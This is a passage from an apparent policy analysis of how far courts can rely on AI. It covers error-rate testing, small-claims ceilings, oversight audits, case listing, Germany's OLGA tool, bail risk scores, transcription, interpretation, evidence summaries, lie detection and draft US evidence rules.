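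Even a good system can fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error. A court could plan a longer test that allows for one error. The upper bound after n cases is then about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 475 cases. Whoever runs the test has to fix these rules beforehand, because otherwise a supplier could keep restarting it. A supplier whose system had a true error rate of 1 per cent would have about an even chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error at least once in 14 attempts.

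The cases must also be independent. If one landlord files 300 claims on the same template, the AI may handle all of them correctly for the same reason, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle other landlords' claims. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the court should normally start counting again after an update.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events does not prove there were none, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors in court decisions, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the true rate of serious errors is probably below 2 per cent.

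An average can also hide a problem that affects one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about drugs whose risks differ between kinds of patient. A court that wants to show an error rate below 1 per cent for people who need an interpreter requires 300 error-free cases from that group alone, and another 300 for each other group it checks separately. If one party in twenty needs an interpreter, a random sample would have to contain about 6,000 cases to include 300 such people. The court could review fewer cases by deliberately selecting more from this group.

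The rule of three is useful only when serious errors are rare. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a 1,250-patient safety study of a painkiller. Finding no liver problems would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Courts face a similar problem because judges make serious mistakes without AI. If unaided judges get 2 per cent of evictions seriously wrong, an accurate test will not show a rate below 0.1 per cent unless the AI prevents most of those mistakes. It is then more useful to compare similar cases decided with and without the AI.

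### Ceilings on the value of a claim

A limit based on the sum in dispute is much easier to enforce, because court staff can read the sum from the claim form. *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, builds a model on this idea. It does not choose its own figure, but gives two existing procedures as examples of low-value disputes: Scotland's simple procedure, for claims of up to £5,000, and the European Small Claims Procedure, for cross-border claims of up to €5,000.

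In these cases, an AI could draft the entire judgment if the judge or one party proposed it. The court would first tell both parties how it intended to use the AI and give them time to object. A single objection would stop the AI from drafting the judgment. The judge would monitor the drafting, check the text and remain responsible for it. The parties would receive a report showing what the judge changed.

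For larger or more complex claims, Deputat would require both parties' consent. The judge would also assess beforehand whether AI was suitable, considering how sensitive the issues were, how difficult the legal reasoning was and how unusual the dispute was. Deputat concedes that judges might not refuse AI often, because people tend to delegate more and more to it.

The sum in dispute is a poor guide to what the parties stand to lose. For a tenant who earns 1,500 euros a month and sues for the return of a 900-euro deposit, more than half a month's income is at stake, while the same sum might be negligible to a property company. Satterthwaite argues in the UN report that people who depend heavily on the outcome of a small claim should not have to give up human adjudication. A low ceiling could also produce a two-tier system in which machines mostly handle poorer people's cases. Small claims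 are not always legally simple either, since a dispute over a 30-euro bank charge may depend on a clause that appears in a million contracts.

Deputat's right to object partly addresses this criticism, because the tenant could insist on an ordinary decision. But her model for small claims treats silence as acceptance, so a defendant who never opened the court's letter would get an AI draft. These are also the kind of cases where routine approval is most likely. Requiring both parties to consent explicitly would protect these defendants better, though far fewer cases would qualify.

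The type of claim may be a better criterion than its value. According to the UN report, some states have begun using, or are considering, automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. European law largely sets the compensation for a delayed flight in advance, so there is less to argue about than in a dispute over a deposit of the same value. A court could apply a ceiling only within suitable types of claim and exclude wages, housing and benefits altogether.

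### Prove the oversight or divide the work

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required tests of how people and the algorithm worked together before deployment. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that officials would have to assume human oversight doesn't work until they had evidence that it did. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would publish a report justifying the choice.

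The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start using the algorithm. One of Green's models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology. The agency would also keep monitoring how people used the algorithm, for instance by checking whether overrides differed by race.

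A court could run the experiments with its own judges. The UN report describes a randomised trial under way in Pakistan in 2025 that compared judges who had JudgeGPT, a purpose-built tool, with judges who did not. Such trials can reveal unexpected problems as well as effects on speed and quality. But good early results may not last. Virginia's judges, for example, changed how they used risk scores over time. Some legal scholars also expect officials who have already decided to buy a tool to write contrived justifications for it.

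These scholars would rather assign each task entirely to people or entirely to a machine shown to be capable of it. They would do this even where human and machine contributions are too intertwined to separate, and even if it meant banning AI from the task.

A strict division of labour between judges and AI is easier to test and enforce than human oversight. A court can run a machine on 3,000 closed files overnight, although people still have to check the results. To test oversight, the court needs judges to review the same files at their normal speed. A division of labour also makes it clear who did what. Its weakness is that many judicial tasks overlap, as summarising evidence does with weighing it. It would also give up the benefit of combining judges and AI in cases where they do better together than either would alone.

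A court could combine the two designs by dividing the work wherever the tasks really are separate. Shared tasks are the hardest to supervise, so the court would require Green's evidence before a judge and an AI could share one. Without that evidence, the judge would do the task unaided.

### Who may audit a judge?

Green's public approval stage is awkward for courts because a government that chooses judges' tools could influence their decisions. Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether to use AI and which systems to adopt, and that courts publish key information so that others can challenge those choices. A legislature could still set limits, such as a ban on AI verdicts, and let the judiciary choose tools within them.

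Checking compliance is harder, since EU and UK law keep outside regulators away from courts' judicial work. *Judges-in-the-loop?* concludes that overseeing high-risk tools is too big a task for the judges who use them to manage alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies because judges may lack full control over the systems. Such a body could consist mostly of judges from other courts and include statisticians and engineers. The technical staff would need protection too. In *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*, Gentile argues that experts who work on court AI must be free from outside pressure, and warns that making judges liable for an AI's failures could influence their decisions.

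Judges can also come under pressure from inside the judiciary. According to the UN report, Chinese courts use AI to evaluate judges' decisions as well as to warn about unusual rulings. An audit of human control could create similar pressure to conform if court presidents used the results to decide promotions.

The auditors should therefore mainly test the arrangement, by measuring groups of judges on closed cases and publishing only totals. Grouping also makes the rate of serious errors easier to measure, because a single judge would need 300 decisions without one to show that her own rate was below 1 per cent. But a good total can hide one judge who signs everything. If it appears from the logs that she opened no evidence in 200 cases, the auditors could refer her to the body that already handles judicial discipline, which would hear her explanation before drawing conclusions.

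A quota for overrides would threaten judges' independence and could also add mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts reach the wrong result and the court requires judges to reverse at least 100. A perfect judge would correct all 40, then have to reverse 60 correct ones. Her error rate would be 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the court had issued every draft unread. If the court instead allowed at most 20 overrides, she would have to leave 20 wrong drafts uncorrected.

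Paperwork can have a similar effect. Green mentions that officials handling child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and he considers this worth studying as a way to improve oversight. In a court, requiring approval would compromise the judge's independence, and requiring her to explain only her disagreements would make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. A court that wants written explanations should require them whether she follows the AI's draft or departs from it.

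## What limits suit filing, case management and pre-trial release?

Much of what a court does before a hearing is office work. Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* reports that the courts service in England and Wales processes more than eight million paper forms a year and has piloted software that reads them. If the software misreads a postcode, a clerk can correct it without anyone losing any rights.

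A few early steps can end a case or push it towards a result. The court may reject a filing, choose the judge, decide whose case comes first, enter judgment against someone who has not replied, or detain a defendant. Small errors matter more at these steps. If software misread a decisive date on one form in a thousand, it would get about 8,000 forms a year wrong, and some of the claims on those forms might miss a legal deadline.

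The judges of England and Wales published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) in October. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), it says AI must not determine the outcome of a case, and that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Requiring this review is sensible for a draft order. But reviewing every estimate of a trial's length would take up attention that judges need for more serious steps, and they would probably start approving estimates in batches. It makes more sense to set a limit for each task according to the harm a mistake could do.

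| Task | What software could do alone | What should need a human order | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a filing | Accept complete claims; point out defects and invite corrections | Any refusal that ends a claim or makes it miss a deadline | Wrong rejections, including those of people who gave up |
| Assigning a judge | Draw at random from the available judges | Any departure from the draw, with a recorded reason | Whether each judge's mix of cases fits chance |
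| Setting priority | Estimate trial length and propose a date | The priority rules, and any postponement for a defendant in custody | Estimated against actual length; waiting times by group |
| Sorting mass claims | Extract facts and group similar files | Every rejection of a claim | Wrong facts, and cases in the wrong group |
| Undefended claims | Prepare the order; issue it for simple business debts if a law allows | Orders against consumers and tenants, and any case where the papers may not have arrived | Serious errors in a random sample of orders |
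| Pre-trial release | Release people in low-risk categories that a law defines | Every detention and every restrictive condition | Missed court dates, new arrests, days in custody and the deference rate |

### Rejecting a claim

Software can safely accept a complete claim because the defendant can still contest it. If the claimant leaves a box empty, the program should identify the box, allow two weeks to fill it in, and keep the original filing date. A staff member should confirm any refusal that would end the claim.

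Complaints are a poor measure of wrong rejections because claimants who give up rarely complain. The court would have to check a random sample of rejected claims, including those that nobody resubmitted.

### Choosing the judge and the date

Manchanda and colleagues found that bail decisions in Harris County depended heavily on the magistrate, so the choice of judge can decide whether a defendant is released before trial. A scheduling program that sent cases to whichever judge finished them fastest might unintentionally steer defendants towards strict or lenient judges. Random assignment avoids this and needs no AI. It also gives judges similar sets of cases on average, so researchers can compare their decisions. A court that replaced random assignment with an optimising program would lose one of the best ways to check its own bail decisions.

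Setting the date, which English lawyers call listing, is harder because some cases have to wait. LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts* reported that more than 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, more than double the 2019 figure. Some 2,600 trials had no date before 2028, and 29 had none before 2030.

The UK government is testing an AI listing assistant called J-AI. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* describes it as flagging cases that may need court action and helping with scheduling. It builds on technology that the National Health Service uses to cut waiting times. A February 2026 ministerial statement, *Court Modernisation* (UK Parliament, 2026), announced pilots at the Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts to give listing officers better information about how long cases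 are likely to take. The judiciary remains responsible for listing.

An estimate of a trial's length can affect how long a defendant spends in jail awaiting trial, even though it doesn't decide guilt. Suppose the tool regularly predicts five days for trials with an interpreter that actually take three. Those trials will be harder to fit into the calendar, so the defendants will wait longer. The court should compare predicted with actual lengths for such groups, and compare their waiting times with those of other defendants. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked the government to publish its evaluations of AI assistants in the Crown Court. The government should also publish any evaluations of J-AI.

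The priority rules affect people more directly than the estimates do. Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts recommended a definitive list of priority factors, each with an objective weight, in a form that a digital tool could use. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) points to a national framework, in force since 1 October, that prioritises cases by the human impact of delay. It does not commit the judges to numerical weights.

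Numerical weights, if published, would be easier for a defence lawyer to challenge than an official's unwritten habits. The lawyer could argue, for example, that the formula gives too little weight to time in custody. Because the weights determine who waits, judges should set them rather than the supplier. A listing officer should also be able to depart from the ranking for a reason the formula omits, such as a witness who is dying.

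The new framework leaves time for corrections. The court publishes a provisional list four weeks before the trial week. A week later, court staff meet prosecutors and witness care staff to check which trials are ready, taking into account anything the defence has submitted. The firm list follows two weeks before the trial week. If J-AI's proposals were used only for the provisional list, the people affected could object before the dates became firm.

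### Sorting thousands of similar claims

Germany's best-known court AI, an assistant called OLGA, came out of the diesel scandal, in which buyers sued carmakers over software that cut emissions only during official tests. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart launched it with IBM in 2022. By 2023, the court had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending, many built from the same templates and some with appeal documents over 180 pages long. The state government confirmed in its reply to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2025), the regional parliament, that the Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court also uses OLGA.

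Spoenle's *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* describes how OLGA works. OLGA extracts facts from the first judgment, the appeal and the response, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the maker recalled the car. The judges choose which facts it looks for and define the groups it sorts cases into. They can then hear similar cases on the same day or insert the extracted facts into a standard decision. A judge can open the passage each fact came from. If the documents contradict each other, OLGA leaves the classification to the judge.

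OLGA's role became more influential after Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed the law on damages in June 2023. Buyers could now claim 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price, but the benefit they had from driving the car and its remaining value could cancel out the loss. The project team therefore connected OLGA to a commercial database of car values so that it could find appeals in which no loss remained. The court can reject these appeals without an oral hearing.

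Suppose a buyer paid 30,000 euros for a car, has had 21,000 euros' worth of use from it, and could still sell it for 10,000. The use and resale value together exceed the price, so no loss remains. But if the database is wrong and the car is worth only 8,000, the total is 29,000 and the buyer may still be owed up to 1,000 euros. A judge who only checks that OLGA copied the mileage correctly will not notice this mistake.

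Spoenle says OLGA does not interfere in decision-making, because judges set the criteria, verify the facts and decide every case. This description fits OLGA's grouping of files better than its search for claims to reject, which affects who gets a hearing even if a judge signs every rejection. The buyer should see the mileage, the car's estimated value and the calculation in time to dispute them. The Stuttgart judges already ask the parties for missing data and give them a deadline to comment, so sharing these figures would add little work.

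Pending appeals fell from more than 28,000 originally filed to fewer than 5,000 by autumn 2025. Spoenle credits OLGA with much of the drop, but the 2023 rulings had also settled the main legal questions, and there was no similar court without the software for comparison. The German federal government insists that a human make the final decision in every dispute, and it also warns of automation bias, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. A court could run a seeded-error test by placing some closed files in the wrong group.

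### Undefended claims and the Estonian "robot judge"

In March 2019, Wired magazine wrongly reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims, and articles such as the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) spread the story. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (Estonian Ministry of Justice, 2022), the ministry called the Wired article misleading and said that Estonia's public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition to start one.

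Estonia does have a semi-automated procedure for collecting undisputed debts. The creditor applies online, and software generates the documents, sends them and tracks the deadlines. A single department of one courthouse handles these cases, which made up about half of all civil cases in 2022. The ministry thought at the time that the procedure could eventually run autonomously.

According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), the procedure covers claims of up to 8,000 euros, and creditors can enforce the resulting payment orders like judgments. People still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and make sure the debtor receives the documents. Parties can learn from the official description that the procedure is expedited, but it does not expressly mention that software helps produce the order.

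The expedited procedure depends on the debtor not objecting, not on a machine weighing evidence. But debtors may stay silent because they are ill, afraid of the court or unable to understand the letter. Estonian judges eventually decided that the procedure was unsuitable for consumer credit. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that many of these cases came from lenders who had not followed the rules on responsible lending. The procedure can turn an unlawful loan into an enforceable order because the borrower did not reply, whereas a judge in an ordinary case would look at the evidence.

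That suggests the limit should depend on whether the law protects people who don't respond. If the bookshop never answers the joiner's invoice claim, software could check the contract, calculate the interest and issue the order, provided the law allows this and a person has confirmed that the papers arrived. The order should say in plain words that software produced it and explain how to object, and objecting should be free. If the law protects borrowers or tenants even when they stay silent, a human should examine the claim before making an order. The court should also have reviewers check a random sample of orders against the original documents.

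### Pre-trial release

Bail is the hardest of these decisions because wrongful detention and wrongful release can both do serious harm, but only wrongful release is ever discovered.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of risk scores by the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who did not, and call their scores S₁ and S₀. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first person the higher score, with ties counting as half:

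AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀)

The six American pre-trial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in the review Dyevre cites therefore ranked such a pair wrongly about 27 to 36 times in 100. But a court has to decide about one person, and it cannot tell from the AUC what score should lead to detention.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court or reoffend if released, and the tool's AUC is 0.70. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 100 of the 200 also wrongly flags about 183 of the 800 who would do neither. Lowering the cut-off to catch 160 wrongly flags about 432. Dyevre rightly treats the choice of cut-off as a value judgement. Legislators or judges should make that choice openly instead of letting a supplier make it for them by labelling some scores "high risk".

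Dyevre also notes that few studies report calibration, which is how well the predicted percentages match what people later do. Judges will naturally take a percentage at face value, so a court should check calibration on its own defendants before displaying percentages.

The most favourable evidence for algorithms comes from a simulation that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, using bail decisions from New York City. They trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct and compared its choices with the judges'. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The simulation counted "crime", which here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Following the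 algorithm could cut crime in this sense by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

Such comparisons are limited because researchers know only how released defendants behaved. Suppose a judge jails 100 people whom the algorithm would release because 10 per cent of released people with similar records got into trouble. A simple simulation would predict that ten of the 100 would do so if released. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If their true rate were 25 per cent, 25 would get into trouble, and the simulation would make the algorithm look better than it is.

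Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with much of this by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants on average, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges gave some indication of how people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. Defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed had no outcomes to use, so the researchers tested a range of assumptions about them. The 41.9 per cent figure probably depends more on such assumptions, because reaching it means releasing many more of the jailed defendants.

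Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to humans. Replacing every judge's decisions was better only under some ways of weighing the harm of jailing against the harm of misconduct. Most tools that courts use are simpler than Kleinberg's model, and in the Dane County trial the score alone did worse than the judge.

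This evidence supports using a well-tested score to question a judge's decision, particularly a plan to detain someone with a low score, but it does not support letting software order detention. Records contain errors and gaps, as the unexplained decisions in Harris County showed, and a defendant needs to be able to point them out to someone who can act on them. The defence should therefore see the score and the data behind it before the hearing, and only a judge should order detention, after hearing both sides. To measure the score's influence, the court could withhold it in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. It should also publish how long people spend in custody, because judges who release nobody would look successful if it published only reoffending rates.

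### When waiting for a judge means waiting in jail

Requiring a human to decide every case can keep people in jail. Suppose 100 people charged with minor offences each wait three days for a bail hearing. A public rule would let software release 50 of them immediately, including 47 whom a judge would have released after the hearing. The rule would spare those 47 people a total of 141 days in jail. It would also release three people whom the judge would have detained, though some of them might have caused no trouble. A court that counted only wrong releases would overlook the 141 days and reject the rule.

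This is the best argument for looser limits, but it applies only to release. Harris County already gives many people charged with misdemeanours a bond under a general order, without an individual bail hearing, and software could apply such a rule within minutes. European and British data protection rules for criminal justice also restrict automated decisions mainly when they harm the person, which makes automatic release easier to justify legally than automatic detention. Imposing a curfew or an electronic tag would still require a judge. England's position statement would probably rule out even automatic release, because the software would be deciding bail.

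The rule could harm other people, however. Someone accused of beating a partner might be home before the partner had found somewhere else to stay, so the law should exclude such charges from the rule, whatever the score. Judges might also come to assume that anyone the software had not released was dangerous. Hiding the score would not prevent this, because judges could infer the result from the defendant's presence at the hearing. Defining the eligible group mainly by charge would help, since judges would then usually know that a defendant was there because of the charge rather than a prediction.

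Technology can also get defendants before a judge sooner. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announces a £17.4 million pilot in at least four police force areas of England and Wales, in which defendants will attend their first hearing by video from police custody. If this produces a hearing within hours, automatic release saves little time and is harder to justify. A legislature could therefore allow automatic release only where the court cannot hold a hearing within, say, 24 hours. It could also set an expiry date for that permission, so that the government still has a reason to pay for enough judges.

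When a courtroom becomes free and both sides are ready, listing software could, without approval, move forward the case of someone in custody awaiting trial, because filling an empty slot delays nobody. A listing officer should decide whether to move a case ahead of others, because that makes other people wait longer, and they may include a victim who cannot move on from the events until the trial is over.

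## What limits suit hearings and evidence?

A mistake about the evidence is harder to undo than a wrong trial date, which the court can change, because the judgment, the payment or sentence, and any appeal all depend on the evidence. Appeal judges work from the written record and usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact because they did not hear the witnesses. If the record is wrong, they can apply the law correctly and still reach the wrong result.

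AI can transcribe, translate, summarise and search what people say in court, and guess whether it is true. Published error rates for these uses in real courtrooms are scarce, so for now a court has to consider mainly who could notice a mistake and whether that person sees the AI's output.

### Transcripts

Developers usually measure transcription by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number spoken. Word error rate treats all words alike. Suppose the joiner testifies for an hour, speaking about 9,000 words, and says, "I was not told the shelves would hold encyclopaedias." The transcript has "now" instead of "not", and that is its only error. Its word error rate is about 0.01 per cent, but the error turns the joiner's best point into an admission. A court should therefore separately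 count errors that change the meaning, especially those in negatives, names, dates and amounts.

In April 2026, the UK government announced a study of whether its own tool, Justice Transcribe, could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts, which contractors currently produce. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* gives no error rate, but cites the benefit to victims, some of whom have had to pay thousands of pounds to read what was said at their own trial. A transcription error might change a ruling if an appeal court uses the transcript, though not if it appears only in a victim's personal copy. Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview* recommends recording proceedings in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious offences, and allowing appeals to the Crown Court only on points of law. AI could then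 transcribe the relevant parts of the recording. Witnesses would not testify again in such an appeal, so they could not correct a mistake in the transcript as they could at a full rehearing.

People who attended the hearing are the most likely to notice an error in the transcript, provided they get it while they still remember what was said. They also need the recording to prove the error. Bulgarian courts have a useful rule for transcripts of covert surveillance. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) explains that if the accused disputes a transcript, the court must obtain the original audio, let the parties listen to it and compare it with the transcript. If they differ, an audio expert examines the recording, and the court may have to exclude the evidence.

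Courts should also compare random passages with the recording. A checker who listens to one minute in every twenty has only a 5 per cent chance of hearing the joiner's "not", so this gives any one party little protection. Over hundreds of hearings, however, the checks would show how often the system changes the meaning, and whether it does so more for people with strong accents.

### Interpretation

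Mistakes in language interpretation are especially hard to notice. If a defendant speaks only Vietnamese and the judge doesn't speak it, neither can tell whether the interpretation matches what he said.

*Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II* (Yates, 2026) cites accuracy scores for AI translation of 80 per cent for Spanish, 57 per cent for Vietnamese and as low as 6 per cent for other languages, all taken from sources that Leveson's review used. Leveson still thought AI might surpass human interpreters in the near future. Yates considers this too optimistic, partly because English courtrooms have poor acoustics and unreliable microphones. Yates gives no comparable score for human interpreters, and newer models may do much better. But accuracy varies so much between languages that a court should approve a tool separately for each one.

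The Law Society has reservations about this part of Leveson's plan. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, said interpretation needs human involvement to capture subtleties and cultural nuances, and that errors could cause miscarriages of justice (Storey, *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts*). The best argument against requiring a human interpreter is that a court may not be able to find one, which can keep a defendant in custody longer. But interpreters are hardest to find for less common languages, where AI is probably also least reliable.

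A reasonable limit would let AI translate practical information, such as the date of the next hearing, but require a qualified interpreter whenever somebody gives evidence. The court should record the original words as well as the translation, so a second interpreter can check a disputed answer.

### Summaries of evidence

Suppose a police officer makes this statement in a robbery case:

> At 21.40 I saw a man in a red jacket run out of the shop with a bag. Ten minutes later I saw the defendant at the station and recognised him as the same man. I recognised the jacket. I had not seen his face.

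An AI summarises it in one sentence: "The officer saw a man in a red jacket run from the shop with a bag and, ten minutes later, recognised the defendant at the station as the same man." Nothing in the summary is false, but a judge who reads only the summary will think the officer recognised the man himself, when he recognised only the jacket.

The difference between the summary and the full statement could affect the trial before it begins. Under guidance that the Judiciary of England and Wales describes, police witnesses ordinarily give evidence by video link if the other side is unlikely to challenge it much, their credibility is not central, and cross-examination can work remotely. Relying on the summary, the judge might let the officer testify by video for ten minutes, although the full statement suggests that the identification could be the main issue in the case.

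A reviewer can find the omission by going through the statement and checking whether the summary reflects each sentence, paying particular attention to words such as "not", "only" and "I think". She would then notice the officer's last two sentences. If she only looks for a sentence to support each claim in the summary, she will miss the omission, because every claim has support. The full check takes a minute for a short statement, but for 400 pages it takes as long as reading them. The defence lawyer has probably read them already, and if her client denies being near the shop, she has good reason to look for weaknesses in the identification, but she can correct the summary only if the court sends it to her.

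Storey reports that Leveson has suggested courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions. According to Szaniszlo, in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, Leveson also recommends summarising the initial details of the prosecution case to help court staff with preliminary reviews. He wants AI only to augment human decisions, and he warns against tools that predict future outcomes. Limiting summaries to case management is less cautious than it sounds. The judge isn't yet deciding guilt, but may be deciding how the court will hear a witness, as in the officer's case.

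The judges' July 2026 response to Leveson reports that criminal justice agencies have agreed on transparency requirements and on the principle that AI must assist human decision-making, not replace it. The response does not discuss AI summaries, but the judges' later position statement includes a duty to verify AI output, which for a summary means reading at least part of the original. A workable rule would let a judge use a summary to find her way around the file or estimate the length of a hearing, but require her to read the witness statement itself before deciding whether the witness must attend or which issues are in dispute.

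Both sides should receive the summary in time to object. The Law Society already supports a duty to disclose AI use in court documents (Local Government Lawyer, *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*). Courts should also disclose their own use of AI if lawyers have to disclose theirs.

### Searching a file

In England, the prosecution must disclose material it does not plan to use if that material could undermine its case or help the defence. A single phone can hold tens of thousands of messages, so prosecutors list the unused material in schedules. Leveson recommends using AI to summarise these schedules and letting the defence propose search terms for the material itself. Szaniszlo reports that Leveson also wants AI to help prosecutors spot gaps in a file, such as missing documents.

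A prosecutor can dismiss a false alarm about a missing document in a few minutes. But if the system wrongly treats a message as irrelevant, that message may never come to light, because the defence doesn't know it exists. Search terms help only with words the defence can guess, so a search for "knife" will not find a message about "the thing from the kitchen".

AI can also add false information to a file. Storey describes a review of a police decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa. The police had justified the ban partly with a report that mentioned an earlier match against West Ham. Microsoft Copilot had invented that match, and anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the fixture.

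The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* promises to test new AI assistants for Crown Court case analysis in controlled environments first. Those trials could include seeded-error tests, in which testers hide helpful messages among the unused material in closed files and publish the share that the assistant misses.

### Detecting lies

Some developers claim that software can detect lying from a witness's face, voice or choice of words. A court usually cannot confirm the result, because it would not need the tool if anyone knew for certain whether the witness was lying. Developers therefore tend to test these tools on research participants who have been told to lie and who have much less to lose than a defendant.

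Even a fairly accurate lie-detection tool would do harm. Suppose 20 of 100 witnesses lie, and the tool correctly classifies 80 per cent of the liars and 80 per cent of the truthful witnesses. It flags 16 liars and 16 truthful witnesses, so half of its flags are wrong, and neither the judge nor the parties could tell which ones.

Language models that read the testimony have a different weakness. Linna and Linna point out that training a model on legal texts does not help it establish whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. They add that when the evidence is too weak to decide, a judge has to apply the rules on who bears the burden of proof. A model that picks the more likely story could skip that step and convict someone who is only probably guilty.

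One argument for allowing lie-detection software is that people are also bad at detecting lies. In most experiments, they distinguish lies from truth only slightly better than chance, and professional experience seems to help little. If a judge's impression of a nervous witness is nearly worthless, it seems odd to reject software that does better.

That is a good reason to distrust demeanour, but a weaker reason to automate the judgement. A careful judge also compares the testimony with documents, looks for contradictions, considers the witness's motives and listens to cross-examination. She can explain her reasons, and the losing party can challenge them. A score of 83 per cent for deception gives that party no reasons to challenge. It would be better for judges to rely less on how witnesses look, and for AI to help with things that people can check. For instance, it could point out that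 a witness who claims to have been at home paid for petrol forty kilometres away. The judge would still decide whether to believe the witness's explanation.

This limit should be open to revision. If a tool ever proved reliable on real testimony, it would be hard to justify denying it to an innocent defendant who wanted it.

### AI output as evidence

A party may also offer an AI's output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match or an estimate of lost profits. The court must then consider both whether the output is authentic and whether the method that produced it is reliable, because a genuine printout can come from an unreliable program.

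In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert used AI, the court can examine that use. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

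Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to AI evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee published the first draft, covering all "machine-generated" evidence, in August 2025. The American Association for Justice objected that this draft could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union said that courts were already seeing such evidence without experts. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI and added a duty to notify the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.

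Rule 707 is still a draft. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee held back the revised version so that technical experts could examine it, and that in October those experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

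Without it, no federal rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The example comes from an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, which Solum (2026) presents in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin proposes a solution based on the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court. Furman's committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI. But the inability to cross-examine an AI could equally be a reason to exclude its output.

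The committee has a separate draft for deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images. A party that calls a video fake would first have to present evidence that could support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. Baker Botts notes that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge, which may explain why the committee is not acting quickly.

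### Letting both sides examine the method

Under a principle in the commentary on the Rule 707 draft, the party facing AI evidence should be able to find out how and why the system works. Courts could adopt this principle without waiting for the rule. Judges would consider whether the training data represent people like those in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system, whether others can reproduce the result, and whether the opponent has access to the system. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show, for instance through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes.

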